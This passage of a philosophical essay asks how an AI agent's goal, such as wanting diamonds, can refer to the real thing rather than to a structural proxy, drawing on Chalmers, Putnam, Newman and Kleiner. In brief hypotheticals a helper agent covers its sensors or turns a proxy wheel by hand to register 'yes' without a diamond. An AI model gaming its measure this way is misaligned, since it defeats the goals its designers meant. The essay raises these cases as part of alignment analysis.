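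Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, because their next state depends on the input, while the clock goes through the same states whatever the input is. But a system that records all its inputs is in a different state after each possible series of inputs, so we can again label each of its states with the state the automaton would have reached. Chalmers imagines a machine that prints zero whatever number it receives, and another that checks whether the number is prime and then prints zero either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it meets the condition for implementing the second, although it never does any arithmetic.

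To solve this, he considers automata whose states have several parts and requires each part to have its own region of the physical system. The trick with the record then works only if every region stores the contents of all the others. With three regions, each would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such a system is still logically possible and that his account needs a further condition to exclude it, perhaps that a uniform mechanism underlies each transition. Shagrir adds in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that even on this account one system may implement several automata at once.

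Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* disputes Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened. Tim Maudlin had raised a similar doubt about consciousness by asking whether we could change someone's experience by blocking a connection that their brain wasn't using at the time. Whatever the answer is for consciousness, an agent that has to choose between actions still has to consider what would happen if it took each one.

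### A better wheel

Chalmers's condition excludes the wheel that depends only on the readings. Suppose the role of "diamond" includes the probability of a diamond after each of the agent's possible actions. The original wheel gives the wrong probability for two of these actions, but the woman next door can correct both if someone tells her what the agent did. When the agent puts a diamond in the box, she sets the wheel to "yes". When it covers the sensors, she gives "yes" an even chance. Otherwise she keeps the old settings.

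| Action | Probability of a diamond | Original wheel stops at "yes" | Improved wheel stops at "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Put a diamond in the box | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Cover the sensors | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The improved wheel also has the right joint distribution with the readings after each action. The transfer theorem applies to each action separately, so we can contrive such a variable whenever we have a record of both the actions and the readings. This record works like the record of inputs in Chalmers's example.

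The improved wheel is a much less dangerous mistake than the original one. A helper that wanted it to stop at "yes" would put a diamond in the box, because every listed action gives the wheel the same chance of "yes" as it gives the diamond. The same is true of any other realizer of the enlarged role, since the role includes these probabilities. So if the agent's utility depends only on this variable, each action has the same expected utility under every realizer, and the helper doesn't need to know which one we meant.

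The helper still goes wrong if it has an option that the role doesn't cover. It might walk next door and turn the wheel by hand, which would produce a "yes" without a diamond. A designer would have to foresee every such option or find a role that extends to new ones.

One could try to cover new options by specifying the direction of causation. The role might require that anything that changes the variable, not only the agent's listed actions, also changes the readings in the expected way. Turning the improved wheel by hand doesn't change the readings, so the wheel no longer qualifies. To use this requirement, the agent's model has to distinguish what changes the readings from what merely varies with them, including for things the agent has never acted on. It also has to determine what counts as changing a hidden variable, which Sutter and colleagues found to be open to reinterpretation inside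 neural networks.

This addition makes "causes" a fixed term, and Putnam would object that the addition is just more theory. The agent's own actions provide a partial answer. An agent can send a command to its motors without interpreting a word for doing so, and it can learn from experience what follows the command. But it has to infer all other causal relations from cases like this, and several theories about them may fit its experience.

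Responding correctly to actions isn't enough, because the log of the corridor agent's moves does this whatever the agent does, and so passes the test that the rock fails. Requiring separate regions for separate parts doesn't help either. Location has only one part, and if the corridor also had doors and lamps, a computer could record each of them in a different chip. Chalmers would not regard this as a fault, because he wants a computer with the right organization to count as running the program, but the right organization isn't enough for someone who wants a robot to be at the right end of a corridor.

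Specifying the direction of causation excludes the log. If someone carried the agent to the right end, it would see "right end", but changing the number by hand wouldn't change what it sees. But the mechanic could connect the agent to a simulator, so that the simulated location causes what the agent sees. The designer could add that "location" names whatever caused such readings before the mechanic arrived. This is how "water" works in Putnam's story about the planet with a different liquid. The definition then depends on the agent's history as well as on the structure of its model.

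### Relations in time and space

Newman's remedy, a directly known relation of "causal proximity", would not exclude the wheel, because a chain of neighbouring events connects the sensors with the wheel as well as with the diamond. Temporal order, which Newman came to prefer, is more useful. It is also easier for a machine to use, because its inputs arrive one after another and it doesn't have to infer their order from a pattern.

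Suppose we also require that "diamond" name something settled before the sensors give their readings. This excludes both wheels, which stop after the readings, and the contrived "location at noon" that depended on what the agent saw at one o'clock.

Temporal order excludes devices that copy the readings, but it doesn't exclude arbitrary groups of boxes. In the example with 8,200 boxes, any 4,100 boxes in the right proportions had the right statistical relations to the readings. No two boxes are in exactly the same state before the sensors do anything, so we can pick out any such group by its members' earlier states, as Putnam did with the rock. Membership in the group then depends only on states that come before the readings, so we would still need something like naturalness to exclude it.

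Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, describes a related proposal by the philosopher Holger Lyre about how brains represent the world. If neural activity matches only the structure of things outside the brain, Newman's objection implies that the brain represents very little about them. Lyre answers that certain relations in space and time carry over from the world to the nervous system, because the sense organs encode spatial changes and temporal differences. The sense organs are the kind of known mechanism that Isaac thinks a claim of shared structure needs.

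Spatial relations are harder for a machine to use than temporal ones. Neighbouring pixels in a camera record light from neighbouring directions, but a program might receive the picture as an unordered collection of numbers. It then has to be told which pixels are neighbours, or infer this from how the numbers vary together. The inference would not determine whether the picture is a mirror image, much as unnamed moves did not determine which end of the corridor was which.

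An agent with a map of space and time can use it to say where and when the diamond is. A definition that relies on such a map is still partly structural, because it identifies the diamond by its relations to other things. But many facts are true of the inside of the box at any moment, and specifying a place and a time doesn't determine which of them the agent should value.

### Similar colours

Kleiner discusses theories that describe conscious experience by its mathematical structure. For example, we can represent colours as points in a space, with similar colours close together. On the usual reading, saying that experience has this structure means that the points are colours we experience and that some relation among them has the right pattern. If there are enough colours, such a relation always exists.

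With people, researchers can avoid this problem by pointing to two shades and saying that they mean the similarity between them. Kleiner quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that pointing to a sample and saying "That is called 'sepia'" helps only a learner who already knows that the word is for a colour. Kleiner argues that pointing therefore fails for animals without language and for language models, which in his view don't use language as people do. This is debatable for a language model's words, which the model learned from people's writing. The difficulty is clearer for an internal variable that has no word attached.

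Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, assigns an elaborate mathematical structure to any physical system in a given state, but doesn't specify which features of experience the structure's relations correspond to. If we apply the theory to a bat and read its claim in the usual way, we learn only how many properties the bat's experience has.

Kleiner's solution is to require more than the relation's existence. There must also be a feature of experience that goes with the relation, and exactly the same changes must preserve both. Suppose the relation pairs red with orange and blue with violet, but not red with blue. If an experience of red and orange changes into one of blue and violet, the felt similarity should remain, and if it changes into one of red and blue, the similarity should disappear. A contrived relation that pairs only red with blue and orange with violet doesn't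 meet the condition, because nobody feels anything that comes and goes in this pattern.

The solution is convincing for experience because we can't invent feelings at will. Kleiner also considers extending it to the rest of the world by replacing changes in experience with differences between situations that the laws of nature allow. But "red with blue, or orange with violet" describes a feature of the world in some sense, and if such features count, every list of pairs has a matching feature. Kleiner accepts that his proposal may be a way to separate real relations from fictitious ones, the defence that Newman considered at length in 1928.

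He also argues that a relation can't meet his condition if its pattern has no symmetries. This would be awkward for anyone who wants to define values, because the right end of de Blanc's corridor was easiest to define when the moves had names and the corridor had no symmetries. His argument would also exclude "brighter than" among five shades, since we can't rearrange the shades and keep the same order of brightness. Kleiner's formal definition seems less strict, because it applies to one pair of shades at a time, and we can replace one pair with another and still have the brighter shade first.

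An agent could use Kleiner's condition to find a value in a model only if it could detect the feature apart from the relation, as people can notice that two shades are similar. The definition would then refer to something besides structure, although the structure would help to single it out. A helper cannot detect what someone else feels in this way, and has to rely on reports and behaviour.

### Pointing at the same stones

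Pointing might also help an agent keep its values when it replaces its model. Nespica (2014), in *On the Unity and Continuity of Science*, discusses the corresponding problem for scientific theories. If an old theory survives in a new one whenever part of the new one has the same structure, it survives too easily. Kenneth Schaffner had raised this objection to a structural account of how one theory reduces to another, since a model of colliding bodies might have the same structure as a model of people exchanging goods. Nespica's remedy, which comes from the philosopher C. Ulises Moulines, also requires links between the kinds of thing in one theory and the kinds in the other. These links depend partly on the cases to which scientists intend to apply the theories.

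An agent that wants diamonds could keep stones that it classified under its old model. When its new model contains protons and electrons but no type-6 atoms, it can re-examine them and look for what the diamonds among them have in common. Unlike de Blanc's search, this doesn't require the two models to have similar structures. The agent only has to find the stones again, which it can do by keeping track of where they are.

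The diamonds in the collection have many things in common, though. They are all hard and made of carbon, they have all been in the same laboratory, and they have all made the agent's sensors read positive. A larger and more varied collection would rule out some of these as the meaning of "diamond", but every stone that the agent classified as diamond by its sensors will have produced a positive reading. The agent has to know already that "diamond" is a word for a material and not for a kind of reading, just as the learner has to know that "sepia" is a colour word.
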